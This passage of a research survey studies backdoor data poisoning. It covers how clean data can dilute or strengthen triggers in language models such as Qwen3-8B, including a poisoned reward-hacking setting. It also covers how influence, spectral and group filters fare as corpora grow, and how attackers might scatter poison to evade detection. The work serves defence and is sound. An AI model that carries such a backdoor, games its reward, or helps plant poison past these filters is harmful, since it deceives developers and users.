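The effects of removing each of the 250 poisoned examples alone add up to only 0.037, while removing all of them together has an effect about 26 times as large. With half of them removed, w would still be 0.93. Lin and colleagues saw similar redundancy in a real image classifier, where the backdoor survived the random removal of half the training set.

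Rubinstein and Hopkins's leverage correction would barely help here. Each poisoned example has a leverage of 1/260, so the correction would raise its score by about 0.4%.

When the attack is weak, the effects of removing single poisoned examples add up to much more of the total effect. At λ = 1,000, removing one poisoned example changes the weight by 0.00064, and 250 such changes add up to 0.16 of the total 0.20. Individual poisoned examples therefore matter more when the backdoor has less effect.

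Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that summed influences also underestimated group effects on real data. They fitted logistic regressions to five datasets, including hospital records, spam and handwritten digits. They removed 1,700 groups from each dataset, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Many groups consisted of similar examples, chosen to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible.

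Influence scores ranked the groups well by effect, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the estimated and actual effects. They were poor measures of the size of those effects, and most of the estimates were too small.

Koh and colleagues also analysed removing several copies of one example. They found that the true effect lies roughly between the influence estimate and a multiple of it, and that the multiple can be larger when regularisation is weaker. In the trigger regression, the multiple for removing all the poison is (m + λ)/λ, which is 26 at λ = 10 and 1.25 at λ = 1,000.

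The good rankings may not hold for poisoned data. Koh and colleagues constructed examples in which estimated effects poorly predict actual effects, and none of their groups came from an attacker. In the trigger regression, the poison's summed influence is 0.037, so a group of clean examples with a summed influence of 0.1 would rank above it, even if removing the poison changed the weight by 0.96 and removing the clean group changed it by only 0.1.

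### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers added clean examples of the same task.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer in German, but asked it only to continue lists of numbers, so its replies contained only numbers. Every prompt included the same user name, which served as the trigger. Training another copy of the model on 5,000 of these replies never made it answer in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the original model had produced without the trigger or the German instructions, the trained model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name, and still answered in English when the name was absent.

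They found the same effect in three other settings:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples named birds by obsolete 19th-century names, and the clean ones used names that are still current. The model learned to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century when it saw the trigger.
- **Reward hacking.** The poisoned examples exploited flaws in how a task was graded, and the trigger was an instruction to do so. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks. The model gave more harmful answers to unrelated questions when the instruction was present.
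- **Handwritten digits.** A small classifier learned from digits with a white patch and a wrong label. The clean examples were the same kinds of digits with correct labels and no trigger patch. The test used other digits, which had never carried the trigger in training.

The table shows how often each model behaved as the poison intended when the trigger was present. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B.

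| Experiment | Poison alone | Poison with matching clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The reward-hacking dataset always had 970 examples, so the higher figure came from fewer poisoned examples, with 20% of the dataset poisoned instead of all of it. The bird-name figures are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers and a manual check found it lenient.

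Longer training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German answers. The type of clean data also mattered, since replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the rate of German answers back to 0%. Removing the names from every prompt had the same effect.

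Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression that has two features, one for the task and one for the trigger. Every poisoned example has both, so either could predict the behaviour. The task feature is stronger and needs only a small weight, which incurs a smaller penalty. But the test questions contain the trigger without the task, so a behaviour linked to the task doesn't appear. Clean examples have the task without the behaviour, which rules out the task as an explanation and leaves the trigger.

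With m poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the behaviour that the regression links to the trigger is

share = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + q n_c))

The penalties on the task and trigger features are a and c, measured in numbers of examples, and a is much smaller than c. The value q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for the same task. Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the share is 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples from the same task (q = 1) raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

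As the matching clean data grows without limit, the share approaches m/(m + c), which is the earlier formula for w with c in place of λ. In the one-feature regression, we assumed that only the trigger could explain the attacker's behaviour. In the two-feature version, clean data can make that assumption true. A large corpus probably does this for the gibberish attack, because it contains plenty of ordinary text that isn't followed by gibberish.

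Two results don't fit the regression. It predicts that poison alone never produces much of the behaviour, but the language model Gemma-3-4b learned to answer in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data. It also predicts that more clean data always increases the behaviour, which wasn't true when poison was scarce. The table gives the highest rate of German answers that Qwen3-8B reached in each of two runs with 500 poisoned lists.

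| Clean lists added | Poisoned lists per batch, on average | German answers |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 | 10% and 24% |
| 50,000 | 1.3 | 16% and 16% |
| 100,000 | 0.64 | 0% and 6% |
| 200,000 | 0.32 | 0% and 2% |

With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% even after Clarke and colleagues added 400,000 clean ones. Adding clean data can therefore still stop a barely sufficient amount of poison from working. These results come from fine-tuning small models, and the numbers may not apply to pretraining.

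### When the poison rate matters

Other theories do predict dilution. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, analyses kernel ridge regression, a mathematical model of very wide neural networks, with m nearly identical poisoned examples. If those examples alone determine the response to the trigger, its strength is proportional to

m / (nλ + km)

where k is a constant that depends on how the model measures similarity. With k = 1, this is the trigger regression with a total penalty of nλ. The strength rises in proportion to m at first and then levels off. If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the total penalty grows too and dilutes the poison.

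Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, make the poison rate and regularisation the main variables. They study linear regression on random data, half labelled +1 and half −1. They add a trigger of strength α to a share θ of the examples, changing the labels of those examples from −1 to +1. When the penalty is close to zero and there are more examples than features, the average response to the trigger is proportional to

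α²θ / (1 + α²θ)

With α = 10, this is 0.5 at a poison rate of 1% and about 0.01 at a rate of 0.01%. So 250 poisoned examples would have a strong effect among 25,000 examples and almost none among 2.5 million.

Since θ is m/n, the expression equals m/(m + n/α²). The term n/α² acts like λ and grows with the dataset even though the penalty is close to zero. It comes from the clean examples, whose features vary at random in every direction, including the trigger's. Each clean example therefore adds to the constraint on the trigger's weight, whereas in the one-feature regression the clean examples didn't constrain it.

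Stronger regularisation doesn't always weaken the attack in this theory. It makes the model rely less on the trigger's direction, but it can also reduce the noise in the model's output. An attack succeeds when the output is on the attacker's side of zero, which depends on the average response relative to that noise. With settings similar to those for handwritten digits and a poison rate of about 1%, Granziol and Flynn found that more regularisation tended to help the attacker. A different penalty, on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the input, reduced attack success in Granziol's image experiments.

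Under both the fixed-count and poison-rate accounts, a backdoor strengthens roughly in proportion to the amount of poison at first and then levels off. The two accounts make the same predictions when the dataset size is fixed, because doubling the poison count then doubles the poison rate. Granziol and Flynn's image experiments changed the poison rate within datasets of fixed size, so they support this pattern but don't show whether the count or the rate determines the backdoor's strength.

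The accounts differ over whether adding data creates more resistance to the trigger's weight. That resistance could come from a growing penalty or from clean examples that contain the trigger without the attacker's behaviour. If a share r of the n clean examples contain it, the one-feature regression becomes

w = m / (m + rn + λ)

Suppose λ is 10, there are 250 poisoned documents, and one clean document in a million contains the trigger. The weight is 0.96 with a million clean documents but 0.20 with a billion. If the trigger never appears in clean text, the weight stays at 0.96. Souly and colleagues used triggers that ordinary text almost never contains, so they tested the kind of backdoor that this regression predicts would be hardest to dilute.

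## Does dilution defeat the filters?

Adding clean data makes poison rare, so a filter with even a low false-alarm rate flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones. This is a bigger problem than the shrinking of every influence score, which doesn't defeat a filter by itself. Adding clean data can also hide poison from filters that rely on the leading directions of the data.

### The case on each side

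Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack at every corpus size they tried. On the argument that dilution defeats the filters, the attacker therefore doesn't have to add documents as the corpus grows, while the leave-one-out effect of a typical example falls roughly as 1/n. Poisoned documents also have similar effects on the model, so removing one changes little. The defender has to find a few hundred documents among many millions, each with an effect too small to measure by retraining.

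The opposing argument is that if a backdoor works, the 250 poisoned documents together determine how the model responds to the trigger, however large the corpus. In the trigger regression, removing one of 250 poisoned examples changes the trigger's weight by about 0.00015, whether there are a thousand clean examples or a billion. Removing a clean example without the trigger doesn't change that weight. On a query that contains the trigger, the 1/n rule may therefore apply to the clean documents but not to the poisoned ones, so the poison would stand out more as the corpus grows.

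Both arguments can be right because they concern different queries. The first applies when a defender has only ordinary queries, and the second may apply once the defender has caught a triggered output. Even then, the advantage depends on how the filter handles curvature, because the poison's scores also shrink as 1/n if the damping in the influence formula grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

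### Shrinking every score by the same factor

Suppose that in a dataset of n documents, a poisoned document has an influence of 100/n and a clean one has an influence of 1/n. With 10,000 documents, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0001. With a million, they are 0.0001 and 0.000001, and the poisoned document still scores 100 times as high. A filter that flags the top 1% of scores is unaffected, but one that flags every score above 0.001 catches the poison in the small dataset and nothing in the large one.

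*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) uses a rank-based threshold to clean training data for summarisation models. It averages the influence of each training pair over 1,000 clean documents, then passes the 20% with the largest absolute influence to a second filter that examines their meaning. Dividing all the scores by 100 would leave the same pairs in the top 20%. But the top 20% of 100 million pairs is 20 million, and the second filter would have to find the poisoned pairs among them.

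Covert and colleagues found that real scores don't all shrink by the same factor as datasets grow. If a poisoned example's score shrank as 1/n^1.5 and a clean example's as 1/n, where n is the dataset size, a hundredfold increase in data would cut the poisoned example's relative influence by a factor of ten. The poisoned example's score could also shrink more slowly than the clean one's, and nobody appears to have measured these exponents for poisoned examples.

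### When noise shrinks more slowly than the scores

A ranking is useful only while the errors in the scores are small compared with the differences between the scores. Suppose again that a poisoned example scores about 100/n more than a clean one, and that each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.002 when n is 10,000. The table shows how AUROC changes under three assumptions about the error.

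| As the dataset grows, the error | AUROC at n = 10,000 | AUROC at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.9998 | 0.51 |
| Shrinks as 1/√n | 0.9998 | 0.64 |
| Shrinks as 1/n | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |

The right assumption depends on where the error comes from. Vary and colleagues separate the randomness of retraining, such as the starting weights and data order, from the randomness of the attribution method, such as which trained model it uses and how it projects the gradients. A defender who retrains without an example faces the randomness of retraining. The seed noise in a model's loss doesn't necessarily shrink as the dataset grows, so the top row may be close to the truth.

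Gradient-based scores have the second kind of error. In the influence formula, the factor of 1/n comes from the curvature and shrinks both the product of the two gradients and any error in it by the same proportion. An error of 10% can therefore remain 10% in a dataset a hundred times larger, as in the bottom row. These scores don't require the enormous number of retraining runs needed to see a single example's effect. Researchers can also reduce the error by averaging the scores over several trained models.

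However, the relative error may grow for other reasons. Developers usually train larger models on larger datasets, and projecting a larger model's gradients to a fixed number of dimensions discards more of each gradient.

Noise can also be a problem when the dataset is tiny. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each training example, they compared 50 models trained with it and 50 trained without it, where each set of 50 consisted of five late checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then tested whether the example's average effect on each test picture differed from zero. The table gives the average p-value, which would be about 0.5 if there were no effects and close to 0 if the effects were clear.

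| Dataset | What varied between runs | Retraining | Influence function | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Starting weights | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.003 |
| Digits | Order of examples | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Starting weights | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Order of examples | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

On CIFAR-10, retraining gave results that looked like pure noise on average, although Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of training and test images with a consistent effect. The cosine similarity between gradients was more stable, but a stable score can still mispredict the effect of retraining. The two datasets differ in much more than size, so comparing them doesn't measure dilution. None of the images were poisoned either, and poison might affect a triggered query more consistently.

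### Rarer poison and more false alarms

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It flags about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so its precision is about 0.25%. The table shows how precision falls as the corpus grows if the number of poisoned documents, the recall and the false alarm rate stay the same.

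| Documents | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 248 | 100 | 71% |
| 1 million | 248 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10 million | 248 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 100 million | 248 | 100,000 | 0.25% |

If the defender only wants to delete the flagged documents, this filter is still practical at 100 million documents, because it removes just 0.1% of the corpus. Checking every flagged document by hand, at one minute each, would take one person about 208 eight-hour days. A flag is also poor evidence against a document's author, since about 404 documents are flagged for every one that is poisoned.

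The defender may not need to read them all. If the poison is easy to recognise, such as gibberish after a strange string, the defender would find the first poisoned document after reading about 400 on average, and could then search the whole corpus for the string. This wouldn't work for poison that looks like ordinary text.

It is also uncertain whether a filter can reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The SCR filter had a rate of 1.12% in the CIFAR-10 test, where it had trusted pictures to work with. That rate would produce more than a million false alarms on 100 million documents.

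To reach 50% precision on the 100 million documents, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 400,000. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents each followed a normal distribution with the same spread, the two averages would have to be about 6.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 5.4 for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Better separation can therefore make up for poisoned documents becoming much rarer. But real scores may have far more extreme values than a normal distribution, and web text contains many odd documents.

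Some filters can work better when poisoned examples are rarer. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) compares each image-caption pair with its nearest neighbours. One of its scores, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions the data around an example have. At a poison rate of 10%, this score had an AUROC of 0, so it ranked every poisoned example below every clean one. At lower rates, poisoned examples tended to score higher than clean ones.

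The change occurs because a poisoned example has more poisoned neighbours when poison is common. A random batch of 10,000 from the 100 million documents would contain 0.025 poisoned ones on average, so a poisoned document would almost never share a batch with another. It should then look isolated, but so would unusual clean documents.

### The gap a spectral filter needs

Spectral signatures face a further problem, because dilution weakens the signal they look for. The guarantee for that filter requires a squared gap of at least 6σ²/ε between the clean and poisoned averages. With m poisoned examples among n, the poison rate ε is m/n, so the condition becomes

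squared gap ≥ 6σ² n/m

With 250 poisoned examples among 50,000, the squared gap must be at least 1,200σ², so the gap must be at least about 35σ. If the dataset grows to 5 million examples and 250 are still poisoned, the minimum squared gap rises to 120,000σ², and the minimum gap rises tenfold to about 346σ. There is no obvious reason for a larger dataset to widen the gap, because it doesn't make the trigger a better predictor of the attacker's behaviour.

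The filter can still work when the condition fails. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* reports measurements that allow a rough extrapolation. With 500 poisoned cars among 5,000 cats, the square of the largest singular value was about 3.55 million, and for the cats alone it was 1.03 million. The separation between the cars and the cats accounts for about 2.97 million of the larger figure, and ordinary variation accounts for the other 0.58 million.

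Now suppose there were 50,000 cats and still only 500 poisoned cars, with the same features.

| Direction | 5,000 cats | 50,000 cats |
|---|---|---|
| Leading direction among the cats | 1.0 million | 10.3 million |
| Direction of the poisoned cars | 3.5 million | 8.6 million |

Each added cat increases the ordinary variation, but the gap contributes little more because the number of poisoned cars stays the same. The filter's leading direction would then describe differences between cats. This calculation assumes that the two directions are perpendicular, and a network trained on more cats would also compute different features. Checking the filter's second direction as well would help at 50,000 cats, but ordinary variation would eventually outweigh the poison's contribution there too.

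SPECTRE's whitening step can remove much of the ordinary variation, but only if it estimates that variation accurately. As the poison rate falls, the variance the poison adds becomes small compared with the errors in the estimate, unless those errors shrink just as fast.

### No direct test of dilution

No published experiment appears to have added clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples and reported how well an influence or subspace filter found the poison. The closest result is for a different kind of filter, in which a language model rates how suspicious examples are. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) doubled the dataset twice while keeping the amount of poison roughly constant. Among the examples the model rated most suspicious, the poisoned share fell from 5 of 7 to 3 of 5 to 1 of 3, but these counts are too small to establish a trend.

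Researchers more often change the poison rate in a dataset of fixed size, which also changes the number of poisoned examples. *TraceGuard* (2026) did this to test a filter that automatically chooses how much data to remove. At a poison rate of 25%, the filter found all the poison from one attack but removed half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. Its rules could also miss small sets of poisoned examples. This is worrying for a diluted corpus, but lowering the poison rate in such a test also weakens the attack, since fewer poisoned examples remain to plant the backdoor.

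The evidence for possible remedies is therefore indirect. The table gives the size of the largest relevant test of each approach.

| Approach | Largest relevant test | Did it include poison? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from a bad output | 50,000 examples | Yes |
| Filtering within a class | 100,000 pictures | Yes |
| Scoring groups by training on random subsets | 1.2 million photographs in about 5,000 groups | Yes, 100 photographs |
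| Recovering single examples from subset measurements | About 11.4 million examples | No, but a smaller test used leaked maths problems |
| Scoring with a small model in place of a large one | About 1.3 million photographs | No |
| Imitating influence scores with an encoder | 10,000 conversations | No, but it included toxic answers |

### Starting from known bad behaviour

Measuring influence on a triggered output is probably the best protection against dilution, since clean documents should have little influence on that output. Influence can be computed for far more than the 50,000 examples in the tests with known poison, since Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on 3.8 million.

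Storage grows in proportion to the number of examples. At LoRIF's medium setting for GPT-2 small, the gradients of about 233,000 blocks of text took up 17 GiB, so 100 million blocks would take up about 7 TiB. That is feasible, but LoRIF at this setting was much less accurate than EK-FAC. At the speed reported for 487 queries, EK-FAC would need about a year to score 100 million blocks.

*SAGE* (2026) starts from a few confirmed poisoned images and a set of confirmed clean ones. Its tests used 500 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and 250 on Tiny ImageNet. For three of the attacks, two confirmed poisoned images were enough to find most of the rest if the clean set covered the classes evenly. In those cases, the filter also removed about 180 to 220 clean images. When the clean set was unbalanced, it removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, sometimes while finding less of the poison.

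A better choice of clean examples can therefore reduce false alarms about tenfold, which matters more as poison becomes rarer. However, it is harder to choose clean examples that cover all the kinds of text on the web than ones that evenly cover ten classes of pictures.

### Filtering by source and removing groups

Another approach is to divide the corpus so that the poison makes up a larger share of one part. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one source with 50,000 documents, the spectral condition within that source would be the same as for a dataset of that size, however large the rest of the corpus became. If the attacker spread them evenly over 2,000 such sources, most sources would contain no poison and almost none would contain more than one or two poisoned documents, so a spectral filter would have no group to find.

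Dividing the corpus by itself also doesn't reduce false alarms. If a filter flags 0.1% of the clean documents in every source, it still flags 100,000 in total. The defender first needs to identify the suspicious sources, as SCR does by comparing classes.

One way to do that is to remove a whole source and measure the effect. In the trigger regression with 250 poisoned examples and λ = 10, suppose the trigger's weight varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01. The table shows how many training runs it takes for the effect of a removal to equal two standard errors.

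| Poisoned examples removed | Change in the trigger's weight | Runs with the group, and again without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00015 | About 36,000 |
| 25 | 0.0041 | 48 |
| 125 | 0.036 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 1 |

These numbers don't depend on the amount of clean data, as long as it doesn't contain the trigger. Removing a source that contains a tenth of the poison is hundreds of times easier to detect than removing one poisoned example. But the defender needs a query with the trigger and has to repeat the comparison for many sources. Training on a large corpus may also be too expensive to repeat even once.

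*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) reduces the compute needed by calculating influence for groups directly, and suggests using this to find mislabelled data. Its experiments were small to medium in scale, and it leaves datasets with billions of examples to future work. The best evidence that groups can reveal poison is still the ImageNet test by Lin and colleagues, which grouped photographs by web address. The poison would have been harder to find if the attacker had scattered the photographs across unrelated addresses.

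### Recovering single examples from subsets

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to work out the influence of single examples from measurements on large subsets:

1. Put every training example in a few of K random subsets.
2. For each subset, learn a small adjustment to the model's internal activations that imitates the effect of training on that subset. The model's own weights stay the same.
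3. Apply each adjustment to the query and record how the loss changes.
4. Look for influences of single examples that add up to the K recorded changes, preferring solutions in which most influences are zero.

If y lists the K changes, w lists the influences and the table M records which examples are in which subsets, the last step minimises

½‖y − Mw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute influences and λ controls how strongly the method favours zeros. This is called sparse recovery, and it works when only a few examples matter for the query. With k such examples among n, the number of subsets needed is roughly proportional to k log(n/k). For 50 influential examples among 11.4 million, k log(n/k) is about 617, and Dagli and colleagues used 1,000 subsets.

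That formula looks promising for diluted poison. For 250 poisoned documents, it gives about 2,100 subsets in a corpus of a million documents and about 3,200 in a corpus of 100 million. A hundred times as much data would need only about 55% more subsets.

But the formula assumes accurate measurements, and dilution makes those harder to get. If each of the 100 million documents were in 12 of 3,200 subsets, each subset would contain about 375,000 documents, with an average of one poisoned document. The adjustment for a subset would have to capture the effect of that one document. The method also assumes that influences add up, which is a poor assumption for near-copies of the same poisoned document.

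Dagli and colleagues trained language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters on 2.7 billion to 18.2 billion tokens. They measured the correlation between STRIDE's predicted ranking of results for different subsets of the data and the actual ranking, where 1 is perfect. STRIDE scored between 0.158 and 0.179, with no clear decline as models and datasets grew, while LoGRA scored between 0.113 and 0.127. STRIDE also took less time, about 10 hours for the largest model compared with an estimated 52 for LoGRA. Although STRIDE scored higher than the other methods, a correlation below 0.2 means its rankings of single documents could still contain many errors.

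In the test closest to a search for poison, Dagli and colleagues put copies of maths problems from a benchmark into web text, fine-tuned a model with 500 million parameters on the mixture, and searched for the copies among the examples with extreme scores. LoGRA found 62.1% of the copies, and combining its list with STRIDE's raised this to 74.2%. Random selection would have found about 1%. Some of the improvement from combining the lists may come from flagging more examples, since a combined list can't find fewer copies than either list alone.

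An encoder called AirRep found even more, including 94.2% of the copies of problems that the model hadn't memorised. It mostly matched text, so its results are weak evidence of which examples had changed the model. Matching text might be enough for a defender if the trigger is a fixed string, and a string that is rare in clean text doesn't become harder to search for as the corpus grows. A trigger that is a style of writing can't be found by searching for a string.

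### Small models and learned encoders

Influence scores take less computation on a small model, so a defender might compute them on one instead of on the large model of interest. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested such proxies by training language models of different sizes on ten mixtures of data and comparing their losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters generally responded to changes in the data much like models with 760 million, although training them took 175 times less computation. Models with 40 million parameters were less reliable, especially on two sets of factual questions.

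They also computed TRAK scores with small image classifiers and used them to predict the behaviour of large ones. On ImageNet, prediction accuracy fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 with classifiers 1,000 times smaller. On CIFAR-10, it fell sharply only with even smaller classifiers.

These results concern ordinary data, and a proxy can reveal a backdoor only if the proxy has learned it. Souly and colleagues planted the gibberish backdoor in models with as few as 600 million parameters, so a small model can learn it. But developers usually train small models on less data. If a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 12 billion tokens contains only about 12 of them. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, so a proxy trained on the sample probably wouldn't learn the backdoor.

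Training the 600-million-parameter proxy on the whole corpus would avoid this, but it would take about 1/22 of the computation needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with about 1/470 when the proxy is trained on the sample.

Encoders can further reduce the compute needed for scoring. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small language model as an encoder to approximate the cosine similarity between gradients from a larger model. The encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers, and comparing two lists gives an estimate of influence. In two pools of 10,000 conversations, each with 66 toxic answers, the encoder had an AUPRC of 0.65 and 0.71. LESS, a gradient method, scored 0.66 and 0.76, and the same encoder without this training scored 0.54 and 0.55.

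Scoring one pool took about 126 seconds with the encoder and 4,800 with LESS. At those speeds, scoring 100 million examples on the same hardware would take about 15 days with the encoder and a year and a half with LESS.

Kachler and colleagues warn that the encoder does much worse on kinds of data it wasn't trained on. Poison is likely to be unfamiliar to it, because a random sample of 10,000 documents from the diluted corpus would usually contain none of the 250 poisoned documents. A poisoned document may also look harmless, unlike toxic answers, which are often recognisable from their text. The encoder could still work as a fast first filter if someone had already found some of the poison and added it to its training data.

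### The answer for each kind of filter

In practice, dilution defeats exact leave-one-out retraining. Seed noise hides the effect of a single example even in small datasets, and near-copies of a poisoned document make that effect smaller still. Averaging over many runs can recover the effect, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed for a small network, but doing so for every document in a corpus would take too much compute. In linear regression, an exact formula replaces retraining, so seed noise is not an obstacle and near-copies are the main problem.

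Dilution doesn't necessarily defeat gradient-based influence. As the dataset grows, the errors in the influence scores can shrink along with the scores, and ranking examples by their influence on a query that contains the trigger may still put the poison near the top. Without such a query, the defender would have to rely on self-influence or ordinary test inputs, which are poor at finding coordinated poison at any scale. False alarms will probably limit the method's precision in a very large corpus, so it is better suited to deleting a small share of the data than to proving which documents are poisoned.

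Subspace filters differ in how much they depend on the poison rate. A spectral filter applied to a whole corpus is the most vulnerable to dilution, because the poison eventually stops affecting the leading directions. Deletion-based subspace sensitivity keeps its ranking as the dataset grows, so its main problem is more false alarms. GradSentry scores each gradient separately, so dilution affects its precision but not its scores.

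Group methods have the best chance of resisting dilution when the attacker's documents share a source and the defender has a triggered output. The group's combined effect on that output can stay large while the corpus grows. An attacker who knows about the filter could spread the documents across many sources, and the defender would again have to find them one by one.

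## Does deleting the flagged examples remove the attack?

Deleting flagged examples removes an attack only if the poisoned examples the filter missed are too few or too weak to create the backdoor again. Recall and AUROC don't measure this. The direct test is to train a new model on the remaining data, then measure how often the trigger still works and how accurate the model is on ordinary inputs.

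### Judging a filter by the retrained model

A filter can remove most of the poisoned examples without weakening the attack. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in a classifier that recognises short spoken commands, described in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 of about 85,500 training clips and relabelled those clips as "left". Then they filtered the data in several ways and retrained the classifier. The table gives accuracy on a test set in which one clip in twelve contained the clap.

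| Filter | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.75% | 86.9% |
| Random deletion | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% | 70.8% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% | 93.6% |
| Perfect filter | 100% | 0% | 0.25% | 94.9% |

Filtering with spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisoned clips, but the remaining 1,600 or so were enough for the attack to work almost every time. The filtering also removed 43% of the clean data, which made the classifier much less accurate.

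Random deletion is a useful control because it separates the effect of removing the right examples from the effect of having less data. *TraceGuard* also used controls that removed a matching amount of data, in tests of 19 attack configurations. The perfect filter shows the lowest attack success rate to expect, which isn't zero because even a clean model sometimes makes the mistake the attacker wants.

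### The same test on different features

Some backdoors are planted by changing only labels, so there are no tampered inputs to find. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, introduced one such attack, FLIP, which a dishonest crowd worker could carry out. It picks wrong labels that make training on unaltered pictures imitate the training of a model with a conventional backdoor. With 1,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 (2% of the training set), the attack success rate was 99.4% and accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.8 percentage points.

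Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, investigated why filters struggle with this attack. They used CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, 1,500 of which had wrong labels. To see whether the filter's test or its features were at fault, they changed the features and kept the test, the labels and the measure of success the same.

Their neighbour test finds the 20 pictures with the most similar features to a given picture and calculates the share with a different label. A dog labelled "cat" should score high if its neighbours are mostly labelled "dog". They also tried a prototype test, which compares each picture with the average features of every class and flags it if another class fits much better than its own. The main version of this test first drops the 20% of each class furthest from a provisional average, to limit the effect of wrong labels on the averages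 it uses.

Dey and Islam took features from three models. The first was a ResNet-32 classifier trained on the poisoned labels. The second was DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, which they used unchanged. The third was a control, the same ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels, which a real defender wouldn't have. The table gives results for the attack that makes the model classify dogs with the trigger as cats.

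| Features | Neighbour test, AUROC | Neighbour test, AUPRC | Prototype test, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2 (small version) | 0.967 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Classifier trained on correct labels | 0.995 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

On the poisoned classifier's features, both tests performed about as well as random scores, which would have an AUPRC of 0.03. The control shows that this wasn't because a small classifier's features are too crude. A network trained to label certain dogs as cats learns to place them near the cats, so their wrong label matches their neighbours' labels.

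Label-free features have this advantage only in tests that compare a picture with its label. Activation clustering instead splits the pictures that share a label into two groups by their features. On the pictures labelled "cat", its AUROC was 0.903 with the poisoned classifier's features and 0.122 with DINOv2's. Like spectral signatures, it relies on the poisoned model having learned to treat poisoned pictures differently from clean ones.

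CIFAR-10 may also have been unusually easy for DINOv2. Its features classify 96.3% of the dataset's pictures correctly by their nearest neighbours, and Dey and Islam didn't test it on unfamiliar material such as medical scans. A ready-made model isn't always necessary, though. Thebaud and colleagues learned features from the poisoned speech clips without using the labels, then deleted every clip whose label wasn't the most common one in its cluster.

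### What the deletions cost

According to Dey and Islam, Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE, a filter that whitens features with a robust covariance estimate, as a defence against FLIP. Dey and Islam reproduced its success on the truck-to-deer attack, then measured how much data it deleted. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the prototype test uses DINOv2 features.

| Attack | Filter | Pictures deleted | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
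|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

In the truck-to-deer attack, both filters almost eliminated the attack, but SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, while the prototype test deleted only 6% of the dataset. The prototype test also brought accuracy close to the 92.6% of a model trained on correct labels. Dey and Islam also compared how much clean data each filter deleted when catching at least 90% of the wrong labels. SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled pictures, and the prototype test deleted 69.

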